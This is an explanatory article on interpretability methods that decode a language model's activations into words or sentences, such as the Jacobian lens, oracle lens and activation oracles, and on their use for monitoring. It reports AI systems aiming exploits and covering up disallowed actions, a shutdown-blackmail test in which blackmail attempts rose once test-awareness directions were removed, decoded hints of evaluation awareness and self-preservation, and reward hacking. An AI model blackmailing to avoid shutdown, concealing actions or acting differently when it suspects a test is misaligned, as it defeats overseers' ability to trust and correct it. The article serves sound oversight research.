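# Decoding a language model's activations into words: the limits of reading one vector at a time and the case for reading whole contexts

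## What activations are and what it means to decode them

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To do this, it turns each piece of the text into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and changes that vector step by step. The vectors at the intermediate steps are the model's activations. They contain what the model has worked out so far, some of which never appears in its output, but a person looking at them sees only numbers.

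Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have built tools that translate activations into either a short list of words or a few sentences. Most of these tools take one vector at a time. How much a single vector can reveal depends on where the model stores its information, which follows from a few facts about the model's design.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

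A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Every layer performs the same kind of computation with its own learned numbers.

For each token position, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers change it, and after the last layer the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next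 token.

Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. Write h_l(t) for the activation at position t after layer l. For layer 20, leaving out some rescaling, the update is

h_20(t) = h_19(t) + a_20(t) + m_20(t)

Here a_20(t) is what the layer's attention step brings in from other positions, and m_20(t) is what its feed-forward step computes from the vector at position t alone.

A vector from a middle layer is therefore the sum of many very different contributions. Examples in the Anthropic paper include the part of speech of the current word, the number of characters in a line of text, particular entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge, psychological states such as desperation, and awareness of being in an evaluation. Each corresponds roughly to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers in the vector rather than any single number, and these patterns overlap.

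### The grid of positions and layers

One vector for every position and every layer makes a grid. Take a context (the text a model has in front of it) of 10,000 tokens, and a model with 36 layers:

| | position 1 | position 2 | … | position 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **layer 36** | h_36(1) | h_36(2) | … | h_36(10,000) |
| **…** | … | … | … | … |
| **layer 2** | h_2(1) | h_2(2) | … | h_2(10,000) |
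| **layer 1** | h_1(1) | h_1(2) | … | h_1(10,000) |

That comes to 360,000 vectors. If each one holds 4,096 numbers, a common size for a small model, the grid holds about 1.5 billion numbers. A single-vector readout, meaning any method that decodes the activation at one position and one layer into words, uses one of the 360,000 vectors.

The count somewhat overstates how much there is to find. Each vector in a column is the one below it plus an addition, so neighbouring layers have a lot in common, and the model computes the entire grid from the same 10,000 tokens. But the cells do differ. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude wrote nothing about arithmetic, but a readout of its activations during the copying gave "nine"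 and then, at later layers, "seven". Someone who decoded only one of those layers could have missed either the answer or the intermediate step.

### How attention moves information between positions

The feed-forward step stays within one column of the grid. Only attention carries information between columns, and only from earlier positions to later ones.

At layer 20, for instance, the model computes three smaller vectors from the activation h_19 at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it compares the query at t with the key at every position s up to and including t, by taking their dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. It then converts these match scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

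weight(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(r)/√d), summing over all positions r ≤ t

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weighted sum of the value vectors, after one more matrix multiplication, becomes a_20(t), the term that attention adds to the residual stream. A layer typically runs dozens of these comparisons side by side, each with its own learned matrices, so one position can draw on several earlier places at once.

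Attention works as a kind of lookup. Suppose token 400 of a contract belongs to a clause setting a notice period of thirty days, and a question about the notice period ends at token 9,900. The information can stay at token 400 until the model processes the question. The query at token 9,900 then matches the key at token 400, which raises the attention weight on that position, and the value vector carries the information to token 9,900. The activation at token 5,000 need not contain anything about notice periods, so a readout of it that never mentions them may be accurate even though the model can answer the question.

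Layer 20 at one position uses the output of layer 19 at earlier positions, so a result that first appears at layer 25 of position 400 can reach later positions only from layer 26 upwards. Without writing anything, the model can therefore carry a chain of computation through the layers only once, ending at layer 36, however long the context is. To continue the chain, it has to write a token, which enters at the bottom layer as a new position. Writing out reasoning gives a model more steps to work with, so the text often contains real working. This is also why people thought of monitoring models by reading that text.

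### Why read activations when the model writes down its reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check these passages for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, because development decisions could undermine it.

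Those worries have since grown. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from these pre-release tests that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

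In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but has moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that black-box methods, which read a model's outputs and written reasoning, will catch less as models do more of their thinking internally. As evidence, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This concern makes white-box monitoring, which inspects the activations directly, urgent.

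The update's other reason for looking inside a model is to investigate incidents that have already happened. Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision. Investigation differs from monitoring because an investigator can spend days on one transcript and check each finding several ways, while a monitor has to use little enough compute to run on everything.

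This evidence shows that we need a way to see the steps a model doesn't write down, but it leaves open whether reading activations provides one. Unwritten steps aren't in themselves a sign of concealment, and most are harmless. For example, Anthropic gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a readout of the model's intermediate layers showed it.

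One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and comes across compromising information about the engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on runs in which Claude did not blackmail anyone and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. Text decoded from its activations nevertheless included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that sentence accurately describes the model's state, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of how Claude would act in a real situation, because a model that has recognised a test may behave differently outside one.

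### Probes and readouts

The older and simpler way to get something out of an activation is a probe, a yes-or-no test for one property. To build one, researchers collect activations from texts where the property is present and from texts where it is absent, and fit a set of weights w and an offset b so that

score = σ(w·h_l(t) + b)

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) A cut-off, say 0.5, turns the score into a verdict. The interpretability company Goodfire provides a recent example. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a high score by cheating at a task, and describes probes that detect the signal in real time. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe of this simple kind costs about 4,096 multiplications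 per activation. That is negligible beside the work of running the model, so a developer can apply it at every position.

A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. A readout in words, such as the Jacobian lens's ranked list of words or a natural-language autoencoder's short passage, can reveal something nobody was looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. When the researchers decoded activations from one such conversation, the text suggested that the model was giving undue weight to the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. That led them to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts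 into English but not the replies. Researchers would probably not have thought to build a probe for this idea beforehand.

Describing activations in free text takes more compute than classifying them with a probe. A natural-language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which Anthropic says makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Free descriptions are also harder to check because they have no labels to compare against, whereas a probe's builders can set aside some of their labelled examples and count how often the probe gets them wrong.

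### The missing answer key

Nobody knows exactly what thoughts an activation encodes. Anthropic says its researchers therefore cannot directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate.

The word "contains" can be read in two ways, which causes part of the trouble. In the broad sense, an activation contains whatever some decoder could recover from it. But the model computes the activation from the text, so a powerful enough decoder might recover much of the text and draw conclusions from it that the model never drew. In the stricter sense, an activation contains only what the model goes on to use. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. When Anthropic replaced the "spider" pattern with an "ant" pattern partway through the computation, Claude answered "6" instead of "8". This is good evidence that the model was using the "spider"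 pattern, but it covers only one item, which researchers had to suspect beforehand.

An activation can be written as a sum of known directions, one per word, but there may be many such sums. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that this is true of its word directions, because there are more of them than there are numbers in the vector. Choosing one breakdown requires an extra assumption, such as a preference for using few words.

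Checking a description against the text the model was reading helps with some claims. If the description mentions a king and the passage has no king, the description is wrong about the passage. But a statement can be true of the passage and still be missing from the activation, because the decoder may have guessed it from a hint. And the claims people most want from a decoder, about suspicions or plans the model never wrote down, are not in the text at all. Decoders that learn from examples have the same problem during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that such tools can train only where researchers can obtain the right answer, for instance because it was in the instructions given to the model, and must then generalize to cases where no one has it.

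The remaining evidence is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the inputs to test whether suspicion of being tested, when it appeared in decoded text, reflected the model's state. The suspicion appeared more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and less often after they rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the decoder were reporting the model's state, but also if it picked up traces of artificial-looking text in the activation and added the suspicion itself.

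Another approach is to use a model organism, a model deliberately given a known hidden property. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and then tested whether investigators using decoders could find it. Because the researchers know the motivation, they can check an investigator's answer about the model as a whole. They still don't know which of the 360,000 cells in a given context carry the motivation, or what else those cells contain.

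## Lenses that return a list of words

The way to turn an activation into words that takes the least compute is to reuse the fixed matrix the model applies after its last layer to score the vocabulary. Researchers can apply this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, usually after some correction, and rank the vocabulary by score. They call such methods lenses, and a lens's description of an activation is the top ten or twenty-five tokens in the ranking.

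### The logit lens

The oldest of these methods, the logit lens of 2020, applies no correction. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.) Its formula is

logit lens(h_l(t)) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l(t)))

where W_U is the model's output matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model itself performs before using that matrix, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

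The logit lens works reasonably well near the end of the network, because most of what is in the activation at layer 33 is still there at layer 36. It fails in early layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, attribute the failure to the assumption that a concept lies along the same direction in a middle layer as at the output. The model's design doesn't guarantee this, because only the last layers have to line up with W_U. Earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix directions in whatever way is useful for the next computation. Petrowitsch and colleagues also summarise earlier tests by Belrose and colleagues, which found that the logit lens favours certain tokens regardless of content, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

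Belrose and colleagues proposed a corrected version of the logit lens, called the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a matrix and a constant vector to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output well, but this is a drawback for studying the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a prompt where Claude had to work out "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" somewhere below it. The logit lens found both words in the upper layers, but lower down it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The paper also found that in the early layers, the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every activation and so provides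 no information about the one being read.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic announced on 6 July 2026, is designed to find which words a slight change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on.

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation h_l(t). The change passes through the remaining layers at position t, and attention carries it to later positions. If δ is small enough, the change in the final-layer vector at any position t' from t onwards is close to

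change in h_final(t') ≈ K δ, where K = ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

K is a Jacobian, a square table whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, K has about 16.8 million entries, and every pair of positions in every prompt has a different K.

A single K mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing with that word in one particular text. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average K over all starting positions t, all later positions t', and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to what models train on:

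J_l = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

This leaves one matrix per layer, which they compute once and keep. The readout of an activation is then

lens(h_l(t)) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l(t)))

The formula replaces all the layers after l with a single matrix multiplication. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The derivation concerns small changes to an activation, but the formula multiplies the entire activation by J_l. The lens therefore relies on the rest of the network being roughly linear over a much larger range than the derivation covers.

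The tuned lens shows "red" because it learns which final vectors usually accompany a given activation, and these include everything the later layers compute. The J-lens shows "Mars" because it measures how a small change to the activation affects the model's later output on average. Slightly strengthening the "Mars" direction makes the word "Mars" slightly more likely somewhere later in the text, which is often enough for the word to rank highly. Anthropic's researchers tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step. The J-lens recovered that step most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It beat both other lenses even when the researchers averaged over only 10 prompts. Through most of the network, it was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which fits the idea that predicting the output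 and reading the steps leading to it require different tools.

### The J-space

Every row of the matrix W_U J_l belongs to one token and is a direction in the space of activations. Write v_w for the direction of word w. Apart from a rescaling that all words share, the word's score is the dot product of v_w with the activation. Similar words have similar directions, so the top of the ranking is often repetitive. To get a less redundant inventory, the researchers look for a short sum that comes close to the activation:

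h_l(t) ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. Without the limit on k, the sums could reproduce any activation. The figure of 25 comes from measurements in the middle layers, where, after a median of about 25 words, adding another word improved the fit no more than adding a random direction did. The paper calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and varies it between experiments.

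With k set this way, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so at least 90% of what makes one activation differ from another lies elsewhere. To study the rest, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many learned features. Most features had little to do with any small set of words. Typical examples were a feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Much of the activation outside the J-space is probably bookkeeping of this kind, but it also contains most of the model's representation of an ordinary concept. When the researchers extracted vectors for about 100 concepts by asking Claude to talk about each one, the J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance. Natural-language autoencoders are trained to describe the whole activation,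 including the part outside the J-space.

### Whether the model uses the words

A small share of the variance could still have a large effect on the model's output. The main evidence that it does comes from swaps like the one that turned "spider" into "ant". On 50 prompts that each required one unspoken step, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along each of two word directions and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The swap changed the answer to match the new word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

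Claude seems to use the intermediate word before it has worked out the answer. The swap could instead have changed the answer directly if the "spider" direction had a bit of "8" mixed into it, so the researchers also tried swapping the answers themselves. Those swaps took effect later in the network than swaps of the intermediate word, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

The Anthropic paper also compares the J-space with everything outside it. For each unspoken step in 90 prompts, the researchers built a vector without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split this vector into a J-space part, with 10 to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed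 so that later layers couldn't put the concept back. For this sort of reasoning, the J-space part therefore matters far more than the rest, despite its small share of the variance.

That doesn't hold for everything the model does. The researchers showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a word on the list doesn't show that the current behaviour depends on it. A word's absence doesn't show that the model lacks the information, either. Claude can break lines of text at the right width while no numbers appear in the readout, but when the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty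 positions in the same passage.

The most safety-relevant experiment used the blackmail test. While Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario, the J-lens returned "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions of 28 tokens that suggested the situation was artificial and ran the test 180 times. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 runs to 13, and the share of runs in which Claude's written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that Claude recognises the test without saying so. Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes Claude less likely to write "fictional", and not having written that it is in a test may be enough to change how it behaves.

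### What an unordered list leaves out

Suppose an assistant with access to a company's email has one of these two thoughts:

| | Thought | Possible readout |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The auditor is lying to the manager, so I should warn the manager. | auditor, manager, lying, warn, email |
| **B** | The manager is lying to the auditor, so I should warn the auditor. | auditor, manager, lying, warn, email |

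The example is constructed, but the problem follows from the arithmetic. Addition gives the same result in any order, so if the words have the same coefficients in both cases, the J-space part of the activation is the same vector. A model that warns the right person must encode the difference somewhere. It might be in slightly different coefficients, at other positions or layers, or in the 90% that the sum doesn't capture, but someone who has only the list can't recover it.

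*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that a list of words doesn't show how concepts fit together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows only that those concepts are present. The paper considers it plausible that the model gives concepts roles or combines them into relations that a flat list can't show. Similarly, if one patient has diabetes and another is allergic to penicillin, a list with all the right words doesn't show which patient has which condition.

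Negation is also a problem in practice. In one set of experiments, Claude copied out a sentence under various instructions about an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the readouts about as often when the prompt said not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. But someone who sees "citrus" in a readout can't tell from the word whether the prompt said to think about citrus fruit or not to think about it.

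Imagined facts raise a similar difficulty. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, while a separate probe for the programming language, built from the part of the activation outside the J-space, barely moved. Seeing "Python" on the list is therefore not enough to tell whether the code is Python or Claude is imagining that it is.

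Words such as "not" and "but" can appear in a readout. When the researchers forced Claude to begin an answer by choosing an option it had said it didn't prefer, "BUT" ranked highly at that point, although Claude usually went on to argue for the option. However, the list doesn't show what such a word applies to. For example, "not", "delete" and "tell" fit both a plan to delete some files and not tell the user, and a plan to tell the user and not delete anything.

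How much a list reveals about degree depends on the vocabulary. In one example, a user says that all their pain has gone after taking some Tylenol. When the prompt gave the dose as 1,000 mg, the top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum"; at 8,000 mg, they were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". So the lens can separate opposite assessments when the language has different words for them. Finer distinctions are harder to read from the list, because a word's score reflects how well the activation lines up with that word's direction, and a high score for "dangerous" needn't mean "very dangerous".

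It is also hard to tell how many thoughts a list represents. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it was full of animal names, including some that came later in the input. These words seem to jointly describe a shared category. When the input words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of those already read at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

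Finally, the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary and shows up as "black". "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "prompt injection" shows up as two entries that the reader has to join. Some ideas have no short name and may be spread across many loosely related words or missing from the readout.

### What the average removes

Some losses happen before anyone ranks a word, because J_l averages over contexts in which the same direction may do different things. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show the mismatch in four open models. They also work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

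‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final vectors. The other two factors both run from 0 to 1: ρ_τ(v) measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c(v) measures how consistent it is across contexts.

If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is 0, because a = 2 but ρ_c = 0, and the lens doesn't respond to it. A direction that raises the score of "Paris" by 0.5 in every context has an average effect of 0.5, and the lens picks up all of it, even though the first direction changes its word's score four times as much in any given context.

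Ostrow and colleagues illustrate context dependence with the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything that follows. Negation plausibly works in a similar way, since the effect of a "not" on the output depends on what it negates. If so, averaging would weaken the signals most needed in a bag of words. This is an inference from the mathematics, since the paper tests its theory on a small artificial prediction task and doesn't measure what happens to negation in a full-sized language model. The paper also shows that a direction the average favours can account for any share of the activation's variance, so the 10% ceiling doesn't imply that the J-space is unimportant.

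*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the J-lens as an attempt to replace the later layers with their best linear approximation. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares fit. In practice there are two errors. The later layers are nonlinear, so no linear approximation can match them exactly, and activations aren't Gaussian, so the average Jacobian isn't the best slope. Ostrow and colleagues object that a Gaussian is the wrong starting point because activations are so far from it, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include this departure as an error term, and on the open model Qwen3-8B they found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output.

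This could explain why J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, which rules out about 12 layers of a 36-layer model. The lens still returns a list for these layers, because a ranking always has a top 25. If Yan and colleagues are right, the noise comes from the approximation, and the early layers may contain content that a better lens would find. Alternatively, the model may not yet have formed anything that can be put into words.

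The Anthropic paper leaves the question open but reports one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, where readouts start to make sense, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Something in the model appears to change at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty, since they could represent "probably France, possibly China" before the model settles on one.

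Better averaging may recover some of what is missing. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the total sensitivity, and that averaging over the rest adds noise. Keeping only the top 10 to 20% of positions noticeably improved the lens's ability to recover intermediate concepts. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each one, and combines the eight matrices with weights that favour clusters with sensible readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that this improves on the original J-lens. But researchers have to fit the weights on tasks whose intermediate step they already know, such as working out "heart" in order to give its number of chambers. The original J-lens needed no such examples. The J++-lens also still uses one matrix per layer, so directions whose effect reverses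 from context to context remain a problem.

### Lenses for phrases

The single-token restriction is easier to lift, but a phrase needs a direction of its own. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that adding up the directions of a phrase's tokens gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one way to get it, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of those passages, subtracted the overall average and rescaled the result to discount directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. On 126 prompts with an unspoken step of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the step got longer, while the template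 lens performed roughly the same. Swapping the template lens's vectors could also change Claude's answers. Claude gives "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but answered "German" when the Tchaikovsky vector was replaced with the Beethoven one. The method has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand, each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

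The Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues generates candidate phrases instead of using a fixed vocabulary. It takes promising first tokens from an ordinary lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into phrases, given the original prompt. It then places each candidate in a standard carrier text, derives a vector from the model's activations on that text, and scores the vector against the activation under study. Across five open models and 2,400 prompts, the correct phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time when the J-lens supplied the first tokens and 54.5% when a related method called the R-lens did, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, so most failures occur because the method never generates the correct phrase.

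Phrases can restore some of the lost structure. Gong and colleagues gave a model two nearly identical puzzles, one of them self-contradictory, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The readout for the contradictory puzzle included "contradiction between the statements", which is more informative than "contradiction" alone, while the readout for the other included "youngest person". But the candidate phrases come from a model that has been given the prompt, so a phrase may come from the text. Only the scoring step ties it to the activation, and a good match shows only that the phrase fits better than its competitors, not that the model had that exact thought.

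Of these lenses, the oracle lens, described in an appendix to the Anthropic paper, produces the output closest to sentences. The researchers first trained a model to convert any phrase into a template-style vector, then froze it. They trained a second model, the oracle, to take an activation and output phrases whose vectors, again with nonnegative coefficients, sum to approximately that activation. On held-out conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. That figure isn't comparable with the J-space's 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally.

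In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens returned "black". The oracle lens, set to return ten phrases of four tokens, returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which specify an action, its victim and the means. At most positions the phrases anticipated the next bit of text. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often read like comments on the situation, such as "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" next to the announcement that the company would wipe the AI system. Continuations that the researchers sampled from Claude at the same places contained no such comments. We can therefore recover who does what to whom within a phrase, but the ten phrases are still an unordered set, so we can't tell how they relate to each other.

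### Whether a list leaves less room for invention

The oracle lens lacks some of the J-lens's advantages. A trained decoder can learn what usually goes together and fill in a likely detail that the activation doesn't contain. The J-lens isn't trained on examples of correct descriptions. It is one matrix, calculated from the model's own sensitivities, and applying it takes a single multiplication per layer. Each word on its list also comes with a direction that researchers can swap or remove to see whether the output changes. For these reasons, the Anthropic paper places the J-lens near the "cheap-and-grounded end" of the available methods. It attributes a higher risk of confabulation, meaning specific claims with no basis in the activation, to methods that write free text. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that the oracle lens probably confabulates less than natural-language autoencoders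 do, because the part that converts phrases into vectors is frozen and can't adapt to details the oracle invents.

The argument seems right, since a list of words makes no statements and so can't contain false ones. But a reader who concludes from "leverage", "threat" and "fake" that Claude is considering blackmail and suspects a test has to infer how the words relate, and can get this wrong. The researchers also couldn't make sense of the top words at some positions, even in the middle layers, and they don't know whether these words were noise, fragments of longer concepts or something they had failed to recognise.

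One experiment gives some idea of how much a list of words leaves out. An automated investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, examined six transcripts and judged eighteen claims about what the model had been thinking. In one condition it could request the top 25 J-lens words at any position, with instructions to treat them as a "bag of ideas, not a sentence". In another, it received text from a natural-language autoencoder. Its scores in the two conditions were similar on four of the six transcripts. On the other two it scored clearly lower with the word lists, getting 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 on a case of reward hacking, and 6.0 against 9.9 on a case where Claude answered an English message in Russian. In the reward-hacking case, the lists contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator reasonably called weak evidence for the claim that the model suspected an evaluation.

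The correct answers in this experiment came from earlier work with natural-language autoencoders, so the comparison favours the autoencoders. In the Russian case, one of these answers was that Claude took the user to be Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The J-lens returned no Russian-related words at those early positions, and the investigator answered that there was no such representation, which counted as an error. The word list may have missed a real representation, perhaps in the part of the activation outside the J-space, or the autoencoder's text may have been wrong.

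## Decoders that write sentences: activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

A sentence can show who is lying to whom, which an unordered list of words can't. To decode an activation into sentences, researchers use a second language model, usually a copy of the model they are studying. They insert the activation where the vector for a word would normally go, and the second model writes text about it.

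Two early methods of this kind, Patchscopes and SelfIE, used the copy without further training and often failed. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) attributes these failures to a mismatch between middle-layer activations and the embeddings that a model's first layer expects. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and middle-layer activations look very different from them. The decoder therefore needs training, but without known correct descriptions of activations, it is hard to say what it should learn to write.

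### Training decoders on questions with known answers

Pan and colleagues got around this by giving a model instructions and training the decoder to answer questions about them. In one example, they told a model to imagine it was a pirate and asked it what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about how the model would behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They recorded Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 15, inserted them at the bottom of a copy of the model together with the question, and trained the copy to produce the answer. Their dataset had 16,732 examples.

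A decoder could do well at this just by recovering the words of the instruction. To discourage that, the researchers often withheld the activations at the instruction and supplied only those at the later text. These still carry traces of the instruction, because attention brings information forward from earlier positions. In one test, a hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and a user asked for a sentence containing the word "antidote". The model's sentence was about a codebreaker, which would also fit Alan Turing. The decoder, given only the activations at the user's message, correctly named information theory as the character's most famous discovery. On the task of uncovering hidden instructions, it was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which was given both the user's message and the reply.

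Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of questions and called them activation oracles. The input to an oracle consists of the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in ordinary English. An oracle can take a single activation or several. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h, early in the network:

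h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that one oracle can handle activations from different layers and models. The training mix has three parts:

| Task | Example question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction that the researchers gave the model |
| Classification | Is this statement true? | The labels in seven existing datasets |
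| Context prediction | Which tokens came just before this? | The text that the model was reading |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much of this data as they like. The full mix had about a million examples, and training an oracle for the small open model Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one processor. But every correct answer in the training data comes from text or labels the researchers already had, so the oracle has to generalize to answer questions about what the model was thinking.

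Some evidence suggests that oracles do generalize. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of the open model Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on made-up facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of an open model. These scores are low, but the oracles can't have found the answers in the prompt, and they can't have remembered them because the researchers built each oracle from the original model, which had never seen the facts.

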